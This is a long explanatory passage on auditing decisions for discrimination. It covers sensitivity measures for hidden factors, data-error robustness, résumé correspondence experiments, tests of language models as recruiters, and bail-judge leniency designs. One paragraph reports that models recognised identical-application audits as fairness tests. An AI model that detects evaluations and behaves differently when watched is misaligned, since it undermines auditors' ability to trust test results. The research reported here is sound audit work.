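The invented lender with the hidden payment histories shows how the modern measures work. The lender ignores group membership but turns down 35% of minority applicants, compared with 25% of the majority applicants matched with them, because more of the minority applicants have bad payment histories.

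Suppose the auditor has 1,000 matched pairs. In about 425 of them, the lender rejects exactly one of the two people, and in about 262 of those 425, that person is the minority applicant. (Pairs with the same decision for both people don't show who fared worse.) If group membership were unrelated to the decisions, the minority applicant would be the one rejected about half the time, and a result as uneven as 262 out of 425 would be extremely unlikely.

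Paul Rosenbaum's measure, Γ (gamma), drops the assumption that the chances are even. Let πᵢ and πⱼ be the two people's probabilities of belonging to the minority, given the recorded covariates and the hidden factor. Γ limits how far their odds may differ:

1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] / [πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership. If Γ is 2, one of two people who look identical in the data may have twice the other's odds of belonging to the minority. In the worst case, the lender always turns down the person with the higher odds, and the chance that this person is the minority applicant rises from one half to Γ / (1 + Γ).

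The auditor raises Γ until a hidden factor and luck together could explain the finding. At a Γ of 1.3, the worst-case chance is 57%, and 262 or more out of 425 would still occur only about 2% of the time. At 1.5, the chance is 60%, and that result would occur about a quarter of the time. The finding stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ is about 1.36. Payment history is stronger than that, since the odds of belonging to the minority are 50 to 30 among applicants with bad histories and 50 to 70 among those with good ones, a ratio of 2.33.

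Γ limits only the link between the hidden factor and group membership. The factor can still determine the decision completely, so Γ is a cautious measure. In the example, the minority applicant was turned down in 262 pairs and the majority applicant in 163, so a hidden factor with a Γ of 262 / 163 = 1.6 could produce the whole imbalance. This would remain true however many more pairs the auditor collected, if the ratio stayed the same.

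### The E-value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, limits both of the hidden factor's links. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, calls it the modern descendant of Cornfield's argument. It starts from the ratio of the two groups' risks, RR, which for the invented lender is 35% / 25% = 1.4:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.4 + √(1.4 × 0.4) = 2.15

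A hidden factor could account for the whole gap if it were 2.15 times as common in the minority and multiplied the risk of being turned down by 2.15. A factor with two weaker links couldn't. But a factor with one weaker link may still be able to if the other is stronger. If it is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *b*, the largest risk ratio it can produce on its own is

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

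Bad payment histories are 50% / 30% = 1.67 times as common in the minority, and they multiply the risk of being turned down by 60% / 10% = 6. The formula gives 1.5, which is more than enough to explain the observed 1.4. An auditor would therefore be wrong to dismiss the problem on the grounds that no hidden factor was 2.15 times as common in the minority.

The E-value also depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or denials. The ratio of approvals at the same lender is 75% / 65% = 1.15, which gives an E-value of only 1.58, so the finding looks less robust than it does when the auditor compares denials.

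Economists at the federal bank regulator found that Black mortgage applicants were about 1.5 times as likely to be turned down as White applicants who had the same three credit characteristics and applied to the same lender. The E-value for that ratio is about 2.4.

### Partial R² and the robustness value

Many auditors use linear regression, and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, designed a method for it. They describe a hidden factor by two shares, each called a partial R²:

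- G, the share of the variation in group membership that the factor explains, out of what the recorded covariates leave unexplained
- D, the share of the variation in decisions that it explains, out of what group membership and the recorded covariates leave unexplained

The size of the bias is then

bias = SE × √(df × D × G / (1 − G))

SE is the standard error of the estimated gap, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of people minus the number of covariates. A larger sample reduces SE and increases df, but these changes cancel out, so the bias stays the same size. The formula is exact for one hidden factor with a linear effect and gives an upper limit for several acting together, even if their effects aren't linear.

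To summarise this in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett calculate how large G and D would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimate to zero. This is the robustness value, RV:

f = |estimate / SE| / √df

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The table gives all three measures for the invented lender. The Γ value is how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be for the finding to lose statistical significance, while the other two are how strong it would have to be to explain away the whole gap.

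| Measure | Strength needed | Actual strength of payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | 1.36 | 2.33 |
| E-value | 2.15 | 1.67 for its link with group membership, 6 for its link with denials |
| Robustness value | 10.4% | 4.2% of the variation in group membership, 27.7% of the remaining variation in decisions |

Payment history explains much less than 10.4% of the variation in group membership, yet it accounts for the whole gap because the lender weighs it so heavily. The robustness value, like the E-value, rules out only factors whose associations with group membership and with the lender's decision are both weaker than the threshold it sets.

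The three scales also can't be converted into one another. In *confoundvis*, which describes software that calculates many such measures, Hait (2026) applies several to one medical data set and gets an E-value of 1.70 and a robustness value of 6.2%. Hait declines to rank the measures because each is meant for a different question.

### Charging decisions by sex and race

Gaebler and colleagues used the partial R² method on real decisions by prosecutors in a large American county about people arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. The prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. The regression adjusted for the alleged offence, criminal history, the place and time of the incident, and whether there was a weapon or body-camera footage, among other things. After adjustment, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely than women to be charged, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 3.7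 points.

The published figures are enough to calculate the robustness value, using the 34,871 cases as the degrees of freedom:

- SE = (0.037 − 0.014) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.00587
- f = (0.025 / 0.00587) / √34,871 = 0.0228
- RV = ½ × (√(0.0228⁴ + 4 × 0.0228²) − 0.0228²) = 0.0226, or about 2.3%

An unrecorded factor that explained 2.3% of the remaining variation in both sex and charging decisions would reduce the estimate to zero. That is equivalent to a weak correlation of about 0.15 with each. A factor that explained about half as much (1.2%) would make the estimate statistically insignificant.

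The data don't include forensic evidence. If strong forensic evidence raised the chance of a charge by 25 points and were 10 points more common in cases against men, then by the omitted-variable formula it would produce a gap of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points in charging rates between men and women, even if prosecutors treated them identically. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that because the data lack information like this, subset ignorability probably doesn't hold exactly.

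To judge whether a hidden factor could plausibly be that strong, they compared it with the covariates they had. They calculated how much of the variation in sex (or race) and in charging decisions each of several sets of covariates explained. A hidden factor as strong as criminal history, or as the presence of a weapon, couldn't change the sign of the estimate for sex. But one as strong as the alleged offence, or as the district where the incident happened, would either almost change the sign or just change it. A prosecutor may well care about the strength of the evidence as much as about the offence, so the finding that men are treated more harshly is not secure.

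The estimate for race was −0.8 points (interval −1.8 to 0.2) in 25,918 cases, meaning that prosecutors charged Black suspects slightly less often than similar White suspects. A hidden factor as strong as the alleged offence could easily change the sign of this estimate. In what Gaebler and colleagues call an extreme scenario, a factor as strong as all the covariates except the alleged offence could turn it into an effect of more than 13 points. They still interpret the results as evidence that perceived sex and race have limited effects on charging in this county.

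### What "robust" means when there is no finding

The robustness value of the race estimate is only about 1.0%, mostly because the estimate is so close to zero. Even a weak unrecorded factor could push an estimate of −0.8 points across zero, but few people would care if it did, so whether the estimate could change sign is the wrong question to ask about a null result.

The sensitivity analysis by Khademi and colleagues has a related problem. They raised Γ from 1 to 10 and recorded the value at which each matched estimate stopped being robust:

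| Matching method | Pay of women and men (Adult) | Arrests of Black-Hispanic and White men (New York) | P-value of the arrest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Robust throughout | Robust throughout | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour, with a limit on distance | Robust throughout | Robust up to 8.5 | 0.12 |
| Matching on covariates within such a limit | Robust throughout | Robust throughout | 0.08 |
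| Full matching | Robust up to 4.5 | Robust up to 3 | 0.36 |

They conclude that their findings of discrimination "or lack thereof" are fairly robust to hidden factors.

A result fails their robustness test if the highest possible p-value rises from below 0.05 to above it as Γ increases. All four p-values for arrests start above 0.05, and the highest possible p-value can only rise, so a null result can never fail this test. Passing it is therefore no evidence that the police treated the two groups equally. It is also unclear what the values of 8.5 and 3 refer to, since those estimates were not statistically significant to begin with. The software may have used a different test from the regression that produced the p-values.

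The Γ values for pay also seem too high. Women's odds of high pay were about 0.56 times men's, so among pairs in which only one person had high pay, that person would be the man about 1 / 0.56 = 1.8 times as often as the woman. Because of the ceiling on Γ, an ordinary test of matched pairs should then stop being significant at a Γ of about 1.8 or less, not at the reported 4.5 or above 10. The pay gap is probably much less robust to an unrecorded factor than Khademi and colleagues report.

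### How strong a factor would conceal discrimination?

When an auditor finds little or no gap, a better question is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to conceal an effect large enough to matter. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula can answer it, because it works for any reference value, not only zero. The auditor chooses an effect and calculates

f = |chosen effect − estimate| / (SE × √df)

and then uses this f in the formula for the robustness value. For the race estimate, SE is 0.0051 and √df is about 161. To conceal a true effect of 5 points against Black suspects, hidden factors would have to lower the estimate by 5.8 points. This makes f about 0.071 and the robustness value 6.8%.

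| True effect on Black suspects' chance of a charge | Strength needed to make it look like −0.8 points | Equivalent correlation with race and with charging |
|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 3.4% | 0.18 |
| +5 points | 6.8% | 0.26 |
| +10 points | 12.3% | 0.35 |

These figures do not account for sampling error. The required strength falls from 6.8% to 5.7% if the unrecorded factor only has to bring 5 points inside the 95% interval.

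The strength of the evidence could work in this direction, because the police may arrest Black people on weaker evidence, as in the simulation by Gaebler and colleagues. It could hide an effect of 5 points if, for example, strong evidence raised the chance of a charge by 29 points and was 20 points more common in cases against White suspects (0.29 × 20 = 5.8).

The two links needn't be equally strong. Evidence could plausibly explain far more than 6.8% of the remaining variation in charging. If it explained 30%, it would need to explain only 1.6% of the remaining variation in race to hide an effect of 5 points. The charging data therefore count much more strongly against an effect of 10 points than against one of 2.

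The auditor has to decide how large an effect would matter, as in equivalence testing. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between certifying that a disparity exceeds the tolerance and screening for early signs of a problem, where missing a real disparity may be worse than raising a false alarm. An auditor who is screening has reason to choose a smaller effect for the calculation above.

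A tolerance also matters when the auditor does find a gap, because a hidden factor too weak to explain the whole disparity may still be strong enough to bring it within the tolerance. Hait's medical example concerns a heart procedure that was associated with 6.3 more deaths per 100 patients. Suppose a hidden condition affected 40% of the patients who had the procedure and 20% of the others. It would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.4 to account for all the extra deaths, but by only 3.4 to account for all but 2 per 100, which Hait uses as an example of a difference that matters.

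### Small errors in the data

Hidden factors can also distort audits that don't match people at all. Many audits of algorithms compare only error rates or approval rates between groups. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied how three common faults in the data could change these metrics:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one, as with performance ratings.
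- Some people may be missing, such as applicants who never got a loan.
- The organisation's other policies may affect the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default.

They examined 14 data sets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. All had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

Their method is to set a limit on the fault, such as 5% of outcomes being wrong, and have a computer search for the largest and smallest values of the metric consistent with the data and the limit. They trained three kinds of model on each data set to satisfy various fairness metrics, then gradually raised the limit.

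Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions, was the most robust metric. It doesn't use outcomes, so wrong outcomes can't affect it. Metrics based on error rates were less robust, and the least robust was predictive parity, which requires the model's predictions to be correct equally often in each group. But robustness isn't a sufficient reason to prefer demographic parity, because the metric also ignores every legitimate difference between applicants.

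In one test, Fawkes and colleagues used a model trained on the Adult data to have equal error rates for both groups. They assumed that at most 5% of outcomes were wrong and at most 5% of people were missing. Under those assumptions, the difference in error rates could be as large as the metric allows.

A few errors in the records can greatly change the measured error rate, as an invented example shows. A hiring tool assesses 1,000 minority applicants. According to the records, 100 of them would have been good employees, and the tool wrongly rejected 10 of these, an error rate of 10%. If 5% of the records are wrong, the tool may have rejected another 50 good employees. It would then have wrongly rejected 60 out of 150, or 40%.

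These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to be concentrated where they do the most harm. Further assumptions can narrow the range a great deal. With data on the COMPAS tool, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that everyone recorded as having reoffended really had, while some reoffenders escaped notice. When they also assumed that whether a reoffender escaped notice was unrelated to the person's unrecorded characteristics, they could calculate one of the error rates exactly. But the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which would make that assumption false and the exact figure unreliable. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to begin with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which ones produce the result.

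### Simpler analyses and compliance rulings

Most of these methods require calculations that many auditors never do. Zhang and Small describe a version that any reader can use with only the published confidence interval. In the charging data, the interval for men runs from 1.4 to 3.7 points, so hidden factors would have to make men at least 1.4 points more likely to be charged for the interval to include zero. The reader then considers whether that is plausible. The same reasoning works for a null result. The interval for race has an upper limit of 0.2 points, so hidden factors would have to lower Black suspects' chance of a charge by 4.8 points for the interval to include an effect of 5 points.

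Zhang and Small also suggest a quick comparison with a recorded covariate. One study found that losing a sibling reduced girls' education by 0.52 years, while having a mother who gave birth as a teenager reduced it by 0.23 years. An unrecorded yes-or-no factor that matters no more than the mother's teenage birth can't account for the whole 0.52 years, even if every bereaved girl has it and no other girl does. However, this example becomes inconclusive after allowing for sampling error. The comparison will seldom reassure a fairness auditor, because residual gaps are often only a few percentage points and many legitimate factors change the chance of a given decision by more than that.

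*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes building sensitivity analysis into formal rulings. A lender would publish a causal diagram before using a model, marking the routes by which sex, for example, may and may not affect a decision. An auditor would then estimate the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed and only the forbidden routes carried the effect. In the paper's example, the model fails if this share exceeds 5%. The auditor would repeat the estimate with a simulated hidden factor of increasing strength and report every result.

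The proposal was tested on 10,000 artificial loan applicants modelled on official statistics from the Palestinian territories. When the data included direct discrimination against women, the estimated share was 43%. With the strongest hidden factor tested, the lower end of the interval was still about 21%, so the finding did not change. On a real set of 1,000 German credit records, the share was about 20% and the lower end never fell below 17%.

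Publishing the whole range is better than reporting only a pass or fail, but Kareem and Çeliktaş chose the strongest factor in the range, and a critic could propose a stronger one. Both of their examples also test whether the finding of a violation survives a hidden factor. A model that passes needs the opposite check, on whether a hidden factor could be masking a violation. The diagram matters even more. When they left out the direct route from sex to the decision, the estimated share fell from 43% to 1%, and the discriminatory model would have passed. A lender that draws its own diagram has an obvious reason to leave that route out.

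### Are recorded covariates a good guide to unrecorded ones?

Auditors usually judge whether a hidden factor is plausible by comparing it with the covariates they have. The main objection to this comparison is that data sets contain the covariates that were easy to collect, and the missing ones may matter more. Hait raises the same caveat about the medical example, in which no recorded covariate came close to the strength needed to remove the effect.

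An auditor cannot safely assume that any single missing factor matters less than all the recorded ones combined. In the confidential mortgage lending data, adding credit scores reduced the gap in denials between Black and White applicants by 3.4 points, slightly more than income, loan amount, location and a few other factors had together.

A large effect doesn't rule out an unrecorded factor either. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients who didn't, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 100 days. But as Zhang and Small point out, the comparison left out the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

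The test with the Windows feature is also discouraging, because the wrong estimate looked more robust than the right one. Young and Dillon used a machine-learning version of the robustness value. It has a third setting, ρ, which is the correlation between the error that a hidden factor causes in predicting the outcome and the error it causes in predicting who gets the treatment. The bias is proportional to ρ. They set ρ at 0.5, higher than its value for any of their recorded covariates. At that setting, a hidden factor as influential as one of those covariates could have overturned an estimate, but at a more typical ρ of 0.1 it would have caused only a fifth as much bias. Whether an estimate counted as robust therefore depended on ρ, which nobody can observe for a hidden factor.

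Cinelli and Hazlett reply that the comparison is only as convincing as the argument for it. Their example is a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. The attackers bombed villages indiscriminately but singled out women for sexual violence, so within a village a person's sex was probably the best predictor of who was harmed. A hidden factor as strongly linked to harm and to attitudes as sex was would reduce the estimated effect by only about a quarter, and one three times as strong would still leave a third of it. The comparison is persuasive because of what is known about the attacks, not simply because sex was recorded. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias (2023)* likewise treats the comparison as a second step, which strengthens a finding only if the researcher can use it to rule out hidden factors strong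 enough to change the finding.

When software makes the decisions, a fairness auditor can sometimes check that none of the unrecorded inputs matters more than the recorded ones. This is much harder when a loan officer or a prosecutor decides, because the auditor has to work out what that person noticed.

Cinelli and Hazlett also found a statistical flaw in the usual comparison. When a regression leaves out a factor, the recorded covariates can pick up part of its influence, so the omission the auditor is trying to assess also distorts their apparent strength. They derived formulas that correct for this and give the largest bias that a factor "k times as strong" as a chosen covariate could cause. Gaebler and colleagues seem to have plotted the uncorrected figures, so their comparisons with the alleged offence and the other covariates are approximate. The correction doesn't answer the main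 objection, because the auditor still has to choose k.

Comparisons can also mislead when the attribute belongs to a place instead of a person. Suppose an auditor studies whether lenders treat applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods worse. Hidden differences between applicants within a neighbourhood can't bias the estimate, but the robustness value is calculated as if they could. Strezhnev shows that this makes findings look more fragile than they are. In a study of American counties and attitudes to climate policy, correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. Strezhnev recommends adding each area's average of the individual covariates to the regression before using them for comparison.

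Evidence from outside the data set is often a better guide than the recorded covariates. Researchers studying a new policy can sometimes use data from before it existed to put an upper limit on the hidden differences, but there is no such period for race or sex. An auditor can still look for other studies that measured the missing factor. For example, The Markup could have used the 35-point gap in median credit scores between Black and White applicants to roughly estimate the bias from leaving out credit scores. It would also have needed to estimate how much 35 points changes the chance of a denial, and how much of the gap remains among applicants with similar incomes and debts. This approach works only for factors that somebody has measured.

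## Which designs avoid relying on recorded covariates?

A sensitivity analysis does not fill in missing factors, but other designs make them less important by relying on a random draw, a second run of the software or a court's rota of judges instead of a complete list of covariates. Each design has its own assumptions, and most answer a narrower question than a matched audit tries to answer.

### Applications that differ only in a name

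In a correspondence experiment, researchers invent job applications, put a randomly chosen name on each and count how many employers reply. The name suggests the applicant's race or sex. The random draw makes

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A

true without any covariates. Here A is the signal on the application, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the employer's replies to the same application with one signal or the other. The researchers wrote everything the employer reads, so the two groups of applications can't differ in some reference or work history that the researchers don't know about.

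Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. Employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names about 50% more often than applicants with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a smaller gap, reported in later papers as 1.6 or 2.1 points.

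These experiments identify the effect of a perceived attribute on one decision, usually the first reply. They don't cover job offers or pay, and researchers can't use fictitious people to study bail hearings or surgery. They also can't detect disparate impact. For example, they would have missed it in Duke Power's diploma requirement, because applications that differed only in name would have received the same answer.

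### What else a name conveys

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. If recruiters avoid names that they associate with poor families, part of the measured gap is an effect of class. Randomising the names doesn't remove this effect, because the class connotation comes with the name. The experiment still correctly measures what happens to people with such names, but it doesn't show how much of the penalty is due to race.

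Researchers can choose names with similar class connotations or add other signals of race, such as membership of a society for Black engineers. These added signals make race clearer but have connotations of their own. Keita and colleagues included such affiliations in their applications, and acknowledge that some of the activities could look relevant to the job.

In the 1990s James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different objection, which applies even if employers think the two groups are equally good on average. Suppose an employer wants people who would score at least 60 on some performance measure. Applicants with a certain résumé score 50 on average in both groups, but the employer believes scores vary more among majority applicants (a standard deviation of 10) than among minority applicants (8). If scores follow a normal distribution, a majority applicant with this résumé has a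 16% chance of reaching 60 and a minority applicant has an 11% chance. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 15% chance will call only the majority applicant.

Suppose the researchers had written a stronger résumé, one that predicts an average score of 70. The chances become 84% for the majority applicant and 89% for the minority applicant. A choosier employer, who requires an 85% chance, would call only the minority applicant.

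The experiment correctly shows that both employers treat identical applications differently. But the size and even the direction of the gap depend on how good the invented résumés are, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of prejudice. The economist David Neumark proposed a correction that uses applications of varying quality. How strongly employers respond to quality in each group then indicates how much the variances differ, provided that employers value the same qualities equally in both groups.

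### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model at little cost. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. Each model had to say whether the employer should phone each applicant, yes or no.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. In 953 pairs it approved only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black applicant. Of the 13 models released since then, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender differences favoured women.

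They attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave after the initial training on text. This explanation is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. The results for the later models are better supported, and they show that an auditor can't assume which group a model will favour.

The experiment by Keita and colleagues found a sex difference in the opposite direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

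The male and female versions of the résumés differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The female versions used words such as "people manager", while the male versions used words such as "technical lead". In a test on 300 résumés with the same wording in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's role. A randomised experiment identifies the joint effect of everything the researchers changed, so the apparent effect of sex includes the effect of any wording that changed with the name.

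Both experiments included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but the models had to make a decision about a phone call in one and give a salary in the other, which may help explain why the results disagree. An employer who wants to know how its software behaves needs to test it on the decision the software will make.

Another assumption is that the decision-maker behaves the same way during a test as at other times. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five recent models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases, without being offered that answer. The models gave the same answers when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may be a sensible response to identical applications.

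When the applications also differed in quality, the models' responses identified the exercise as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran still found no significant racial or ethnic differences in hiring, lending or medical triage after correcting for the number of comparisons. A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who doesn't randomise the order could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

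### A model that looked fair on biased data

Data from a correspondence experiment can also help an auditor check software that learned from human decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Sariola, Button and colleagues, used an experiment on age by Neumark and two other economists. They had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back middle-aged applicants 18% less often than young ones, and applicants in their mid-sixties 35% less often.

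Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict which applicants would get a callback, as a company might to automate its hiring. They measured fairness by the false-positive rate, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model would have selected. They subtracted the rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones, so a positive gap favours younger applicants.

This measure treats the employers' decisions as correct, which is a mistake if the employers discriminated. Suppose, with invented figures, that among applicants who got no callback, the model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants and 20 of 100 older ones. The measure counts all of these selections as errors, so the gap in error rates is 10 percentage points. Now suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks they shouldn't have, and that 20 of the 100 older applicants should have got one. If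 the model selected 15 of each 20, the corrected figures are 45 of 120 and 5 of 80, a gap of 31 points.

A common way to make such a model fairer is to delete some of the older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Sariola and colleagues tried this and measured the result in two ways:

| Model trained on equalised callback rates | Gap measured on the employers' decisions | Gap measured on corrected decisions |
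|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −3.1 points, apparently favouring older applicants | 4.2 points, favouring younger applicants |
| Neural network | Much smaller than the corrected figure | 9.5 points, favouring younger applicants |

The last figure is the disparity of about 10% that the paper reports. When the researchers also trained the random forest on corrected decisions, its gap fell to 1.7 points.

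To correct the decisions, they estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then cancelled callbacks for some younger applicants and added them for some older ones until the rates were equal. Random assignment justifies the equal rates, because the invented applicants of different ages were equally qualified by design. But random assignment doesn't show which individual decisions to change, and the size of the measured gap depends on that choice.

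The printed procedure is also odd because it gives the extra callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, who would seem the least likely to have lost a callback because of their age. This may be a misprint. Either way, the finding that biased records can hide a model's bias is more secure than the figure of 10%. An auditor with experimental data could avoid the problem by comparing the shares of younger and older applicants the model selects, since this needs no corrected decisions.

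### Changing the attribute in an algorithm's input

When software makes the decision, an auditor can observe both potential outcomes for the same real person. The auditor runs the software on an application, changes only the recorded race or sex, and runs it again. The difference between the two results is Y(1) − Y(0) for that application. The auditor needs access to the version of the software that makes the real decisions, but doesn't need ignorability or a similar person from the other group. If the software gives varying answers to the same input, the auditor has to run each version of the application several times.

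This test shows whether the software uses the recorded attribute directly, at least for the applications tested, but not whether it uses proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about the attribute. For example, an invented program gives applicants 10 points for a degree and 4 for living in a certain district.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
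| Have a degree | 60% | 40% | 0.20 × 10 = 2 points |
| Live in the district | 50% | 25% | 0.25 × 4 = 1 point |
| Average score | 8 | 5 | 3 points |

Changing the recorded race doesn't change anyone's score, although White applicants score 3 points higher on average. Many programs, like the mortgage underwriting software, don't have race as an input, so they pass this test automatically.

The auditor can also change the address. This shows that an address in the district is worth 4 points, but the auditor still has to decide whether the preference for that district has a legitimate business reason or is a way of excluding Black applicants.

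Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, build this choice into the calculation. They divide the effect of race or sex on a résumé's score into a direct effect and an indirect effect:

- Direct: E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Indirect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(0))]

W(0) stands for the qualifications, name and address the person would have had as a member of the comparison group. They then split the indirect effect into a part that runs through education and work experience, which they treat as legitimate, and a part that runs through names and addresses, which they treat as proxies. In the invented program, the direct effect is zero. If race accounts for all the differences in the table, the first indirect part is 2 points and the second is 1 point.

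The split can depend on which factor the auditor changes first, for example if a program gives points for an address only to people with degrees. Yu and colleagues average over both orders. They point out that other auditors could reasonably sort the factors differently.

Estimating the indirect effects brings back the problem of hidden factors. Rerunning the software shows how a degree changes its output, but not how many more Black applicants would have had a degree if they had been White. The auditor has to estimate that causal effect from data about people. Yu and colleagues could specify how the characteristics were related because they created 60,800 artificial résumés from American population statistics, but an auditor with real applicants can't do this.

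Deleting names and other obvious fields doesn't remove the proxies. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney with different hints about the applicant's background, such as community activities and interests. All the résumés listed the same language. Nine language models identified the intended background, for example Chinese or First Nations, about 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the hints were explicit, and their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the hints were faint.

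Software that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When the same models scored the résumés for a job, Chen and Xiao found that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Their test of shortlisting was weaker because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

### Judges assigned almost at random

Auditors of human decisions can sometimes compare judges who see similar cases, though they can't rerun a judge's decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this comparison to study pretrial release in New York City. The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 points after adjusting for the courtroom and time.

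Bail judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which Arnold and colleagues define as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The researchers therefore wanted to compare White and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They could not match defendants on this behaviour because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. Risk-adjusted regression would predict it from recorded covariates, but judges also see things that aren't recorded.

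Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating only each group's average risk. They could do so because judges take turns in each courtroom, and neither defendants nor lawyers can easily choose which judge hears a case. Judges in the same courtroom and period therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others. The method has four steps:

1. For each judge, calculate the share of White defendants released and the share of those released who then commit misconduct. Do the same for Black defendants.
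2. For each group, plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates. Misconduct tends to rise with the release rate, because more lenient judges release riskier people.
3. Extend the curve to a release rate of 100%. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate would equal the group's true average risk. No judge does this, but several come close. The preferred curves give an average risk of 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.
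4. Use these averages to work out how often judges release defendants from each group who would behave alike.

The citywide figures show how the last step works:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Were released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Were released and did not | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Release rate of those who would commit misconduct | 20.4 / 34.6 = 59.0% | 23.1 / 43.6 = 53.0% |
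| Release rate of those who would not | 56.3 / 65.4 = 86.1% | 46.4 / 56.4 = 82.3% |

White defendants had an advantage of 6.0 points among people who would commit misconduct and 3.8 points among people who wouldn't. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the average advantage is 0.39 × 6.0 + 0.61 × 3.8, or about 4.7 of the original 7.2 points.

Arnold and colleagues did this calculation separately for each judge and adjusted for courtroom and time. They found that 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62%, which they round to about two-thirds) were due to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. The rest reflects differences in risk, which would have caused omitted-variable bias in a simple comparison.

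The estimate depends on the curve in the third step. The 62% comes from the most flexible of three curves, while a straight line and a quadratic curve both give 79%. If the auditor draws no curve and uses only data from judges who release about 90% of defendants, the disparate impact could be from 4 to 7 points. With White defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for there to be no disparate impact, which is far above any of the three estimates. The evidence that a disparate impact exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact share of the gap.

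When Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for criminal history and type of crime, the estimate fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points. They attribute the drop to included-variable bias, because judges may treat Black defendants worse by giving those characteristics too much weight.

The design assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release the defendant. It also assumes that misconduct is the right standard. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but the main analysis also counts new arrests as misconduct. Arnold and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of it.

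If police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same behaviour, the method counts the extra arrests as higher risk. It then treats some detentions as justified when a broader audit might not. Arnold and colleagues state that they hold such earlier discrimination fixed, so even an estimate of zero wouldn't show that it had no influence on release decisions.

The method also needs many decision-makers who see comparable cases and differ in leniency. A lender that randomly assigns applications to loan officers could use it if some officers approve nearly everyone. A lender that uses one program with one cut-off has no such variation, unless it sometimes approves applicants at random.

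### Records from before a treatment existed

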